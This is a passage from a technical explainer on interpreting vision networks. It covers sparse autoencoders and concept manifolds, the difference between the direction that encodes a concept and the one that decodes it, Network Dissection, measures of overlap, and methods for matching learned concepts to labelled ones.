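All these repairs still assume that a concept is one direction, which does not fit some properties. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, and a network could represent it as a circle in a plane. Because an SAE's codes are non-negative, two learned concepts can reach only the wedge between their directions, so the SAE needs at least three to cover the whole circle. It may also use twenty, each active for a narrow range of hues, and in either case no single learned concept represents hue as a whole.

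*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how learned concepts represent curved shapes, or manifolds, in general. In the best case, called capture, a small fixed group of concepts spans the shape and is active for every point on it. In shattering, different concepts cover separate stretches of the shape. Dilution is a mixture in which many overlapping concepts are active at once and no small group is enough to span the shape.

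They built artificial activations, each combining a few of 48 known shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs on them. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four concepts were active at a time, and did worse with fewer or more. They then trained five kinds of SAE on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs needed many more concepts to rebuild a shape than the shape has dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some learned concepts responded to a particular decade, and others responded to a particular last digit, so they became active once every ten years.

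This is another possible explanation for why dictionaries change with the seed. A circle can be divided into arcs in many equally good ways, so two runs may divide the same circle differently. Low agreement between individual concepts would then be weak evidence that the two dictionaries contain different information.

Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of concepts after training. They record only whether each concept is active, then fit a model that assigns every pair a coupling. After accounting for all the other concepts, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two concepts belong to the same shape, since concepts covering neighbouring arcs of it may be active together, while those covering distant arcs never are. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature,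 colour and political bias. Comparing the concepts' directions did not reveal these groups, because arcs on different sides of a circle point in different directions.

They call the method a workaround because it depends on how cleanly the SAE has divided the shape. They did not apply it to a vision network. Fel, Wang and colleagues suspected that concepts in DINOv2 occupy bounded regions, but it remains unclear how many of the model's apparently unnameable concepts are pieces of a larger shape that people could name.

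## Why a concept has one direction that encodes it and another that decodes it

A concept's decoding direction generally differs from its encoding direction, because the decoding direction must also cancel out whatever else the activations contain. Confusing the two leads to mistakes about where a network stores a concept and whether the network uses it.

### A signal and a distractor

The difference already appears in a model with two ingredients:

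x = αs + βd.

Here s is the concept's encoding direction, also called the signal, and α is the concept's strength in one patch. The distractor d represents something else that changes the activations, and β is its strength. To read α, a researcher needs weights w for which w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. Then w·x = α for any value of β.

Suppose a layer has two units. More sky raises only the first, so s = (1, 0). A brighter photograph raises both equally, so d = (1, 1). If α is the amount of sky and β the brightness, the activations are (α + β, β). The first unit alone mixes sky with brightness, but subtracting the second unit removes the brightness, so w = (1, −1).

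| Patch | Sky, α | Brightness, β | Activations, x | Reading, w·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 |

The decoding direction gives both units weights of the same size, although sky has no effect on the second unit.

To get back from w to s, the researcher records the reading z = w·x for many patches and computes

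ŝ = cov[x, z] / var[z].

The covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and we calculate it separately for each unit. In the table it is 0.25 for the first unit and 0 for the second, and the variance of z is 0.25, so ŝ = (1, 0). The formula works because z equals α, which makes the numerator s·var[α] + d·cov[β, α]. If the two strengths are independent, the second term is zero, and dividing by the variance of z leaves s.

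### Why a probe's weights are not a map

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) made this argument about brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists often train a classifier to distinguish two experimental conditions using many measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes or voxels (the small volumes of the brain that a scanner measures). Many researchers took a large weight on a channel to mean that it was strongly related to the condition.

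In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the conditions differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1's correlation with the condition is 0.83, and channel 2's is 0.04. The best weighted sum of the two channels has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

Conversely, the correct weights can ignore a unit that carries the signal. If s = (1, 1) and d = (0, 1), the correct weights are (1, 0), even though the second unit carries as much of the signal as the first. For the same reason, a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero does not make the weights a map of the units the concept affects, because a probe can read a concept that affects many units from only a few of them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that when two voxels are almost equally informative, the fitting procedure may select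 one and leave out the other.

The covariance formula repairs this, and Haufe and colleagues proved a general version. For any set of linearly independent readings, exactly one linear encoding model leaves only noise that is uncorrelated with the readings. Its directions are the columns of

A = Σₓ W Σ_z⁻¹,

where the columns of W are the decoding directions, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Σ_z is that of the readings.

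They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. The decoding weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true encoding direction when fitted without a penalty, and 0.76 when fitted with the best penalty they tried. Conversion raised these correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. In real scalp recordings, a single source in the brain explained each of five converted directions with a correlation of at least 0.96, but the correlations for the raw weights were only 0.27 to 0.56.

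For a probe fitted by least squares, the conversion gives the same direction as the covariance between each unit and the label. With a yes-or-no label, this is the direction of the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, so a researcher can estimate the encoding direction without fitting a probe. The signs of the results can depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled. For this reason, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the sizes of the results when it applies the conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity.

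In a network, the same confusion can spoil a test of whether a concept matters. In the sky example, w = 2s − d, so pushing activations along w adds sky and removes brightness. Suppose a class score equals the second unit's activation, which depends only on brightness. TCAV measures how the score changes along a probe's direction, which here is w. The rate would be −1 for every photograph, which suggests that sky lowers the class score. The rate along s is 0, which is correct.

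### Learning both directions without labels

The conversion needs a decoding direction to start from, and a probe gets one from labelled images. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead learn both directions from unlabelled ones. Their model allows many concepts, several distractors and a constant offset c:

x = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + c.

The offset shifts every reading w·x by the same amount, so a reading is meaningful only when compared with others, such as the average over many patches.

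The method finds the decoding directions by clustering patch embeddings by direction. Each cluster has a detector, yᵢ = σ(wᵢ·x − bᵢ), where σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, the patch's membership in cluster i. To encourage each patch to belong to few clusters, training divides its memberships by their sum and reduces the entropy of the resulting shares, which is 0 bits if one cluster has the whole patch and 2 bits if four clusters share it equally. A patch with one membership of 0.01 and no others would also have an entropy of 0 bits, so another loss term pushes memberships towards 1. Further terms favour a wide gap between members and non-members, and prevent clusters from being almost empty or containing nearly every patch. Unlike NMF or an SAE, the method is not trained to reconstruct the activations.

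Doumanoglou and colleagues call the encoding directions signal vectors. They compute the signal vector for concept i with the covariance formula, using only patches in which detector i finds the concept. This restriction matters when concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so across all patches, the strength of "car" falls as the strength of "tree" rises. Without the restriction, the formula would mix a negative amount of the tree direction into the car direction.

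Their synthetic data show the size of this effect. In every patch, one of three concepts has a strength between 2.75 and 5, and the other two have strengths between 0 and 2.25. Applied to all patches, the formula gives s₁ − 0.4s₂ − 0.4s₃ for the first concept. Applied only to patches where the first concept is the strong one, it gives s₁, because the three strengths vary independently there. An additional training term pushes each wᵢ towards a right angle with the other concepts' signal vectors, so that its reading does not pick up those concepts.

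Uncertainty Region Alignment adds a connection between the directions and how the network uses them. It assumes that the network's prediction should be uncertain when the evidence about every concept is ambiguous. A detector's output is ambiguous where wᵢ·x = bᵢ, so the evidence about every concept is ambiguous where these boundaries intersect. During training, the method moves every patch embedding of an image to this intersection, passes the result through the network's remaining layers and measures the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. It then adjusts the directions to raise that entropy, keeping the network fixed.

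In the unconstrained version, the embeddings take the shortest path, while in the constrained version they move only along signal vectors. In the two-unit example, suppose the sky detector's threshold is 0.5. Patch 4, at (3, 2), has a sky strength of 1 and a brightness of 2. The shortest path leads to (2.75, 2.25), where sky strength has dropped to 0.5 but brightness has risen to 2.25. Moving along s leads to (2.5, 2), where sky strength is also 0.5 but brightness is still 2.

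### Results on synthetic data and real networks

The synthetic embeddings have eight dimensions, three concepts and two distractors. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 3,000 images of two patches each, where the pair of concepts determined the class. Without labels, their method found three detectors that each matched one concept perfectly, and the signal vectors aligned with the true encoding directions. When the right-angle term was removed, the detectors still found the right patches, but their typical error in measuring a concept's strength rose from 0.06 to 0.31, and the signal vectors became less accurate. The method does not estimate distractors, but the learned weights were still perpendicular to them. The conditions were favourable because the data followed the linear model exactly and the method was given the correct number of concepts.

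They then applied the method to the last convolutional layer of five image classifiers, using images from Broden, a collection with 1,197 labelled concepts. They used the labels only afterwards, to name each detector with a procedure called Network Dissection. The table compares the methods, each with 448 directions, on ResNet18, a network trained to recognise places. Precision is the share of the patches a detector selects that have its label, and recall is the share of the patches with that label that it selects.

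| Method | Patches with at least one detector active | Active detectors per patch | Precision | Recall | Different labels found | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 75% | 8.89 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 65 | 0.73 |
| NMF | 51% | 1.79 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 194 | 0.69 |
| Direction pairs, unconstrained | 86% | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 222 | 0.59 |
| Direction pairs, constrained | 86% | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 223 | 0.61 |

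The new detectors were more precise than those from NMF, but they missed about four-fifths of the patches with their label. With 512 directions, detectors trained on the labels had about the same precision as the constrained version (0.84 against 0.81) but three times its recall (0.60 against 0.20). Doumanoglou and colleagues think the strict limit on memberships may cause the low recall. Merging all detectors with the same name raised recall to 0.35, so several detectors had each captured part of one named concept.

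The new method had a large advantage over NMF on two other networks but none on the fourth, VGG16. On VGG16, NMF had a precision of 0.62, and the two versions of the new method had 0.59 and 0.61. NMF could not run on the fifth network, EfficientNet, because some of EfficientNet's activations are negative. On that network, with 1,120 directions, the unconstrained version had a precision of 0.76, compared with 0.28 for PCA.

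The new directions did less well in the last column of the table, which reports a sensitivity test called RCAV. A higher score means that pushing activations along the directions changes class probabilities more consistently. The new directions scored lowest on ResNet18. On the other networks the differences were small, and on VGG16 they scored highest. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction that mixes several concepts affects many classes, while a purer one affects only a few. If so, a method that separates concepts well would get a lower average score.

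Moving embeddings along signal vectors appears to help the method find directions that affect the network's predictions. On ResNet50, 1,353 of 1,792 directions had a statistically significant effect on at least one class with the constrained version of this alignment, compared with 393 with the unconstrained version and 370 with no alignment. The gain was slight on ResNet18, where the constrained version found 304 such directions out of 448, compared with 264 for the unconstrained version and 291 with no alignment. Only the constrained version includes the right-angle term, so alignment may not account for the whole gain.

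Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the roles of the two directions more directly in a small experiment. They trained a network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, after adding the word "rook" as a watermark to half of the rook images. When they later added the watermark to every test image, the network classified every piece as a rook, so its accuracy was 34%. Their method found a detector for the watermark without using labels. They also used labels to calculate the difference between the average activations with and without the watermark, and the detector's corresponding signal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with this difference.

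They then used the detector to locate the watermark and subtracted the signal vector there, without retraining the network. Accuracy rose to 65% on watermarked images and fell from 93% to 92% on clean ones. Subtracting the decoding direction instead did not improve accuracy.

Nobody knows the true encoding directions for ordinary photographs. As a substitute, researchers altered a photograph's pixels step by step to increase a detector's reading and recorded how the patch embeddings moved. On ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of signal vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. The agreement was clearly worse when the researchers estimated the signal vectors from all patches. This check is indirect because altering the pixels may also change other contents of the patch.

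### Concept contribution maps

With both directions, a researcher can calculate how much each concept in each part of a photograph contributed to a prediction. The calculation applies to networks that average the embeddings over all patches before a final linear layer. If u is the list of weights that this layer uses for a class, the contribution of concept i at patch p is

(u·ŝᵢ) × (aₚᵢ − aₚᵢ⁰).

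The first factor uses the encoding direction and measures how much the class score rises as the concept becomes stronger. The second uses the decoding directions and measures how much more of the concept the patch contains than a baseline at which the detectors classify concepts as neither present nor absent. Plotting the product for every patch gives a concept contribution map. A concept's absence can also support a class, because if the concept lowers the class score and the patch contains less of it than the baseline, both factors are negative and their product is positive.

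Doumanoglou and colleagues applied this to a photograph that ResNet18 had correctly classified as a baseball field. The class score was 19.7, and the baseline's was almost zero. The largest positive contributions came from the presence of "batter's box" and "baseball stadium" and the absence of "train" and "forest road". Only 0.28 of the score remained unexplained, but the sum includes a correction for imperfect training of the directions. The correction reversed the sign of at least eight contributions, including the one for "train", so the smaller contributions are unreliable.

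### When the assumptions fail

The covariance formula returns an encoding direction even when the network does not encode the concept linearly, so obtaining one is not evidence of linearity. Suppose a layer represents hue as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with all hues equally common. If a researcher uses the first unit's activation as the reading of hue, the formula gives (1, 0) as the encoding direction, which describes only a change between two opposite hues.

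Superposition causes a different problem, because it leaves some concepts with no exact decoding direction. In the earlier example with three concepts in two units, the directions for sky, boat and tree add up to zero, so any weights that give zero for boat and tree also give zero for sky. Every concept has an exact decoding direction only if no encoding direction is a weighted sum of the others, and that condition cannot hold when there are more concepts than units. Doumanoglou and colleagues never used more directions than units in their experiments. They see no technical obstacle to using more, but the right angles their method aims for could then be only approximate.

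An SAE also has two directions for each learned concept, one in its encoder and one in its dictionary. Doumanoglou and colleagues left tests on vision transformers and an experimental comparison with larger SAE dictionaries to later work.

Concepts that occur together violate the assumption of independence. In the sky example, suppose patches 1 and 4 are twice as common as patches 2 and 3, so that sky tends to come with brightness. The weights (1, −1) still read sky perfectly, but the covariance formula now gives

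ŝ = s + 0.67d = (1.67, 0.67).

Pushing activations along this vector to add sky would also add brightness. Restricting the calculation to patches that contain the concept removes the effect of mutual exclusion, but it doesn't help if the strengths of the two concepts also rise together within those patches.

Haufe and colleagues do not regard such a result as an error in itself, since the second unit really does vary with sky in these images. By contrast, a probe's weights can be large even for a unit that is statistically unrelated to the concept. But Haufe and colleagues point out that analysing the data cannot reveal whether two processes are linked by nature or only by the choice of stimuli.

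If the link is perfect, so that β = kα, the model reduces to x = α(s + kd) and the decoding direction becomes ambiguous too. Weights that respond only to the distractor can then decode the concept just as accurately as weights that respond only to the signal. If boats always appear with a proportional amount of water, we can separate the two only by adding images in which they vary independently.

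## Testing learned concepts against labelled ones

The directions in a fitted dictionary don't come with names. One way to name a learned concept is to run the network on images that people have labelled and find the label that best matches when the concept is active. The name depends on the images, the labels, and how the researcher scores a match.

### What the labels can reveal

Researchers mostly use three collections of labelled images:

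| Collection | Images | Labels | Labels apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | Scenes, objects and textures | 1,197 words of six kinds | Pixels, or the whole image for scenes and textures |
| CUB | Birds | 312 attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill | The bird in the image |
| COCO | Everyday scenes with several objects | 80 kinds of object | The whole image, when used to test SAEs |

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced Broden, a dataset that merges five older collections of labelled images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) lists its concepts as 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376, more than Broden's total of 1,197 concepts, presumably because some words belong to several categories. Merging the collections removed some distinctions. A pixel that one source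 labels "left front cat leg" becomes "cat" and "leg" in Broden, along with a colour such as "black", so Broden cannot be used to test whether a network distinguishes left legs from right ones. The number of examples also varies widely, averaging 59,250 images per colour but 38 per scene.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a learned concept will score poorly if it matches something people would understand but Broden has no label for. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a learned concept has no meaning. CUB is an extreme case because it labels birds in detail but not the branches they sit on.

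Labels can also be wrong, or more specific than the learned concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* gives several examples, using the four images that most strongly activated the learned concepts matched to each label. For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds were orange underneath, so the learned concepts matched the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", the birds appeared to have striped breasts, but some were mislabelled. None of the four birds for "purple underparts" had the attribute, which is very rare in CUB. All four images for the COCO label "sports ball" were of tennis, but at least one had no visible ball. Only the striped-breast mismatch is clearly due to wrong labels, but all of these mismatches lower the score.

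### Different images, different names

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of images affects the names units get, by naming the same units with two image collections. The units came from a ResNet18 trained to recognise places. The collections were two parts of Broden, ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both with labels for objects and parts. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names from the two collections. Unit 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, and unit 384 was named "washer" and "bicycle" respectively. Other units' names changed less, for example from "plant" to "potted plant".

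Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's score for the name from the other collection was usually below 0.04, the normal minimum for a match. This suggests that the two names usually aren't both partly right, as they would be if a polysemantic unit responded to both pool tables and horses.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept activation vectors separately on Pascal and ADE20K, for 32 concepts that appear often in the two collections combined. The vectors identified their concepts well within each collection, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. They suspect this is because the collections' images differ in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images.

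The difference between decoding and encoding directions may explain part of this result. A concept activation vector is a decoding direction, so the vectors for "rock" could differ because rocks appear with different distractors in the two collections, even if the network encodes rocks the same way. Converting both vectors to encoding directions would be one way to check. This explanation does not apply to the 60 renamed units, because naming them did not involve fitting weights.

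Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training images. For a network trained on a broad mixture of photographs, a match on CUB, which contains only bird images, would be evidence about how the network represents birds, but the match might not hold for striped shirts or orange cars.

### The question behind each score

Once the images and labels are fixed, researchers can compare them with the network in several ways, which can give different answers:

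| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Does one unit or learned concept mark the parts of images that have the label? |
| F1 matching | Is one learned concept active in images with the label and inactive in the others? |
| Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) | Do a few learned concepts together cover the images with the label? |
| Quantized reverse probing | Do all the labels together predict which images the network represents similarly? |
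| Linear probe | Does a weighted sum of all the activations predict the label? |

### Network Dissection

Network Dissection treats each unit of a convolutional network as if its purpose were to outline one kind of thing. Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Record the unit's activation at every location in every Broden image, and choose a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
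2. Enlarge each image's grid of activations to the resolution of the labels, and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
3. For each label, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either marked or labelled, summed over the images. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Name the unit after the label with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

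Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people have labelled 3,000 pixels as "wheel", and 600 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is 600 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 600) = 0.18, so the unit counts as a wheel detector unless another label scores higher. A researcher can apply the method to a learned concept by replacing the unit's activations with the concept's strength in each patch of each image.

Because a unit marks so few pixels, even a minimum IoU of 0.04 can be out of reach for a label that covers a large area. If a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels and "sky" covers 20%, the IoU is at most 0.5/20 = 0.025. A unit that marked only sky would then fail the test, while one that marked only a label covering 1% of pixels could score 0.5. These limits are approximate, because for each label Zhou and colleagues count only images that have some label of the same category. Still, the fixed minimum favours labels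 that cover small areas. The minimum is a convention, and Zhou and colleagues report that changing it alters how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank against each other.

Network Dissection compared its labels with human judgement on a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. People described what each unit responded to, and raters then checked those descriptions. In the first convolutional layer, raters confirmed descriptions for 57 of 96 units, including 36 for colours and 2 for objects. In the last convolutional layer, they confirmed descriptions for 194 of 256 units, including 12 for colours and 114 for objects. Other raters judged the names Network Dissection gave, and found them most accurate in the last layer and less accurate for textures and in early layers. For one unit, Network Dissection gave the name "crosswalk" where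 people had written "horizontal lines".

Zhou and colleagues also rotated a layer's axes at random, which made each unit a weighted mixture of the original units. A linear probe can undo a rotation, so it can still decode everything it could before. But the rotation destroyed matches between units and labels. Network Dissection therefore measures whether a concept has its own unit, which a probe's accuracy does not show.

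### Which measure of overlap to trust

IoU is only one measure of overlap. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared it with 17 others and illustrated the problem with a unit that responds to pets. Their six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active for the first three. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is added here to their example:

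| Candidate name | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Precision is again the share of active images that have the label, and recall the share of labelled images that are active. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms, because they use the label to predict the unit.) Precision cannot separate "pet" from the overly general "animal", and recall cannot separate it from the overly specific "dog" and "cat". IoU and F1 both pick out "pet". They always rank candidates in the same order, because

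F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

In many studies, people see only the images that activate a unit most and judge whether a name fits them. This measures precision but not recall, so the name "animal" would pass for a unit that responds only to dogs.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. They took a correct name for a unit and either removed half of the labels for that concept at random or added false ones until there were twice as many. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve.

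Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, failed both tests. When a label is rare, nearly all agreement comes from images where the unit is inactive and the label is absent. If a unit perfectly detects a label that applies to one image in 1,000, removing the label from half of those images lowers the unit's accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995. This problem matters particularly for SAEs, whose learned concepts are usually active in few images.

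In another test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they already knew, such as the outputs of a classifier, and checked how reliably each metric ranked correct names above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 on average, and F1 and IoU both scored 0.81. They think correlation did better because it accounts for how strongly a unit is active, whereas F1 and IoU require a cut-off between active and inactive, and no single cut-off suits every unit.

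Even a sound measure can give the wrong name if there are too few images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this error for randomly sampled images. When a researcher compares a unit with C labels, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that each measured IoU is within

r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

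of its true value, where n is the number of images in which the unit is active or the label is present. With a list the size of Broden's, C = 1,197. If δ = 0.05 and n = 200, r is 0.16, so names whose scores differ by 0.1 could easily be in the wrong order. Reducing r to 0.05 takes about 2,150 such images. This is a worst-case limit, and actual errors are usually smaller.

Accuracy is calculated over all the images, so random sampling affects it less than the other measures. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, the error in estimated accuracy shrank fastest as they added images. Researchers can thus estimate accuracy precisely from few images, but it is still a poor measure for choosing a unit's name when the label is rare.

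Yan and colleagues also propose a check called the bootstrap. They draw images at random from the labelled collection, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, and then name the unit using that set. They do this 100 times. If the unit gets the same name in 95 or more of the runs, the name does not depend much on which images happened to be in the collection. On ResNet50, names from Network Dissection were more stable than those from a method that relies on a model trained with captions. The bootstrap would not reveal the problem that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, because every new set comes from the same collection. A unit could be named "pool table" in nearly every run on ADE20K even if Pascal would lead to a different name.

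### Matching a label to several learned concepts

CUB's attributes describe a whole bird, and an SAE trained on class tokens gives one code per image, so there are no regions to compare and F1 matching uses whole images. It counts a learned concept as active in an image if the concept's code entry is above zero. For each label, it then computes every concept's F1 score and selects the concept that scores highest.

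Matching a label to a single learned concept can underestimate how well a dictionary covers that label when feature splitting has divided it among several concepts. In June 2026, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* introduced FBMP, which can match a label to several learned concepts together.

Suppose there are ten images and "striped" is true of images 1 to 4. Learned concept A is active on images 1 and 2, perhaps because they show zebras, and learned concept B is active on images 3 to 5.

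| | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |

F1 matching selects A and reports 0.67. FBMP also begins with A, but then removes images 1 and 2 from the striped images it still has to cover, leaving images 3 and 4. With only those two left to cover, B's F1 score is 0.80 and A's is zero, so FBMP selects B next. It counts the pair as active on an image if either concept is, which raises the F1 score for the original label to 0.89. FBMP stops when adding another concept would not improve this score, or when it reaches a maximum number of concepts, usually three.

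The paper's formula for the final score combines the concepts with AND, although the algorithm uses OR. The formula appears to be a misprint. With AND, a pair would be active only where both concepts are, so A and B, which are never active on the same image, would score zero.

Always choosing the concept with the highest F1 score can end the search too early. Suppose the dictionary also contains a concept C that is active on images 1 to 7. It covers every striped image, and despite three false alarms its F1 score is 0.73, higher than A's. If FBMP selects C first, no striped images remain to be covered, and the search ends at 0.73. The recommended version therefore selects concepts with the F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight:

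Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.5.

A now scores 0.83 and C scores 0.63, so FBMP selects A and then B, and reaches 0.89. The final score is always F1, and β affects only the selection.

OR is the right operation when each learned concept covers some instances of a label, as A and B do, but not when a label requires two properties at once. The paper motivates FBMP with the example of a "striped belly" that a dictionary splits into one concept for stripes and another for the belly. But joining those concepts with OR would also select birds with striped wings and birds with plain bellies.

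### How well SAEs match labels

The average F1 score over all labels is called the MATCHScore. Larger dictionaries match more labels by chance, so the team that developed FBMP subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They applied this adjusted score to SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 class tokens, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 concepts. Most of their results appear only as graphs, but the text describes where the scores peaked. With up to three concepts per label, they were:

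| SAE variant | CUB, CLIP | CUB, DINOv2 | COCO, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peak at 512 | Peak at 512 | Stable or still rising at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | Peak at 256 | Peak at 256, sharp drop at 512, partial recovery | Stable or still rising at large sizes |
| TopK | Peak at 2,048 | Rise up to 2,048 | Rise, then level from about 512 to 1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Dip at 256, then rise to 4,096 | Rise to 4,096, highest of all variants | Rise, then level at about 2,048 |

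FBMP scored higher than F1 matching for every variant, and the version that selects concepts by F0.5 generally did best. On CUB, its advantage was larger for DINOv2 than for CLIP.

Joining the concepts with the highest individual scores works much less well than FBMP. For a Matryoshka SAE on COCO, joining the ten best concepts for each label gave an adjusted score of 0.08 with a dictionary of 256 concepts and 0.16 with 2,048. FBMP, allowed up to ten concepts, scored 0.34 and 0.40 respectively. Concepts that score well individually often cover the same images, so joining them mostly adds false alarms.

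No dictionary size suited every case. The decline on CUB may come from overfitting, since BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed new bird images less accurately as their dictionaries grew. COCO's scenes are more varied and may give a larger dictionary more to represent. Matching scores were higher on COCO than on CUB, probably because COCO's 80 object categories differ more from each other than CUB's 312 bird attributes do. Higher matching scores did not always mean better results in the same team's tests on pairs of edited images.

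Scores also depended on the number of learned concepts active per image. TopK SAEs with 1,024 concepts scored best on CUB with 16 or 32 active, while their scores on COCO were stable up to 32 and then fell.

When the team allowed up to 20 learned concepts per label, half of CUB's attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. They conclude that an attribute needing that many has not been learned properly. A name that applies only to a combination of a dozen concepts also does little to explain any one of them.

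They tried a matching method that also uses the strengths in the codes. It performed about as well as FBMP on COCO with small and medium dictionaries, but on CUB it did barely better with a trained SAE than with an untrained one. This seems to conflict with the advantage Oikarinen and colleagues found for correlation, but most of the units they tested have no natural boundary between active and inactive. An SAE sets most of its code entries to exactly zero, so ignoring strength may lose less information.

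On CUB, all four variants scored well below linear probes trained on the same CLIP activations, so the activations contain information about the attributes that no single learned concept or group of three isolates. Part of the gap is expected because the SAE found its concepts without labels.

The probes' scores help explain a poor match. If a probe also fails to predict a label, the problem is probably in the network or the labels, and a better dictionary would not help. Many labels are hard to predict. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of an ImageNet network and found that the labels in Broden and CUB were much harder to predict than the place and bird classes that researchers use those labels to explain. For example, "bathroom" was easier to predict than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub".

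SAEs may still match labels better than older methods do. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs fitted to the activations of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and tested against the labels in ADE20K. The SAEs outperformed k-means, PCA and semi-NMF on almost every measure of agreement.

### Predicting clusters from labels

All the scores so far compare learned concepts with one label at a time. Suppose "red" is true of images 1 to 5, "apple" is true of images 4 to 8, and a learned concept is active only on the red apples in images 4 and 5. Its F1 score is 0.57 for each label, although "red apple" describes it perfectly. FBMP would also miss this match, because it combines learned concepts, not labels.

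In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) combine the labels instead. They use k-means to group images with similar activations into clusters, usually 1,000, and then train a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from all of its labels. This is the reverse of a probe and resembles an encoding model, but it predicts a cluster rather than the activations themselves.

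The score is the mutual information between clusters and labels, which is the amount by which knowing an image's labels reduces uncertainty about its cluster:

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term depends only on how many images are in each cluster. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known, which Laina and colleagues estimate from the classifier's errors on held-out images. An imperfect classifier inflates this estimate, so apart from sampling error, the method underestimates the mutual information.

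They illustrate the difference from ordinary probes with red and blue squares and circles. Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers, and the four kinds of image form equally large clusters in the corners of a square. Here are two possible layouts:

| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | Red squares | Red squares |
| Bottom left | Blue squares | Blue squares |
| Top right | Red circles | Blue circles |
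| Bottom right | Blue circles | Red circles |
| Accuracy of shape probe | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of colour probe | 100% | 50% |
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In both layouts a vertical line separates squares from circles. In layout 1 a horizontal line also separates red from blue. In layout 2 the red images are in opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the blue ones and the colour probe does no better than guessing.

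The reverse classifier works equally well in both. It can give each cluster one point for matching the image's shape label and one for matching its colour label, so the correct cluster always scores highest. The four clusters are equally common, so their entropy is 2 bits. Shape and colour together identify the cluster, so the mutual information is also 2 bits. With shape labels alone, two clusters would still be possible and the mutual information would be 1 bit.

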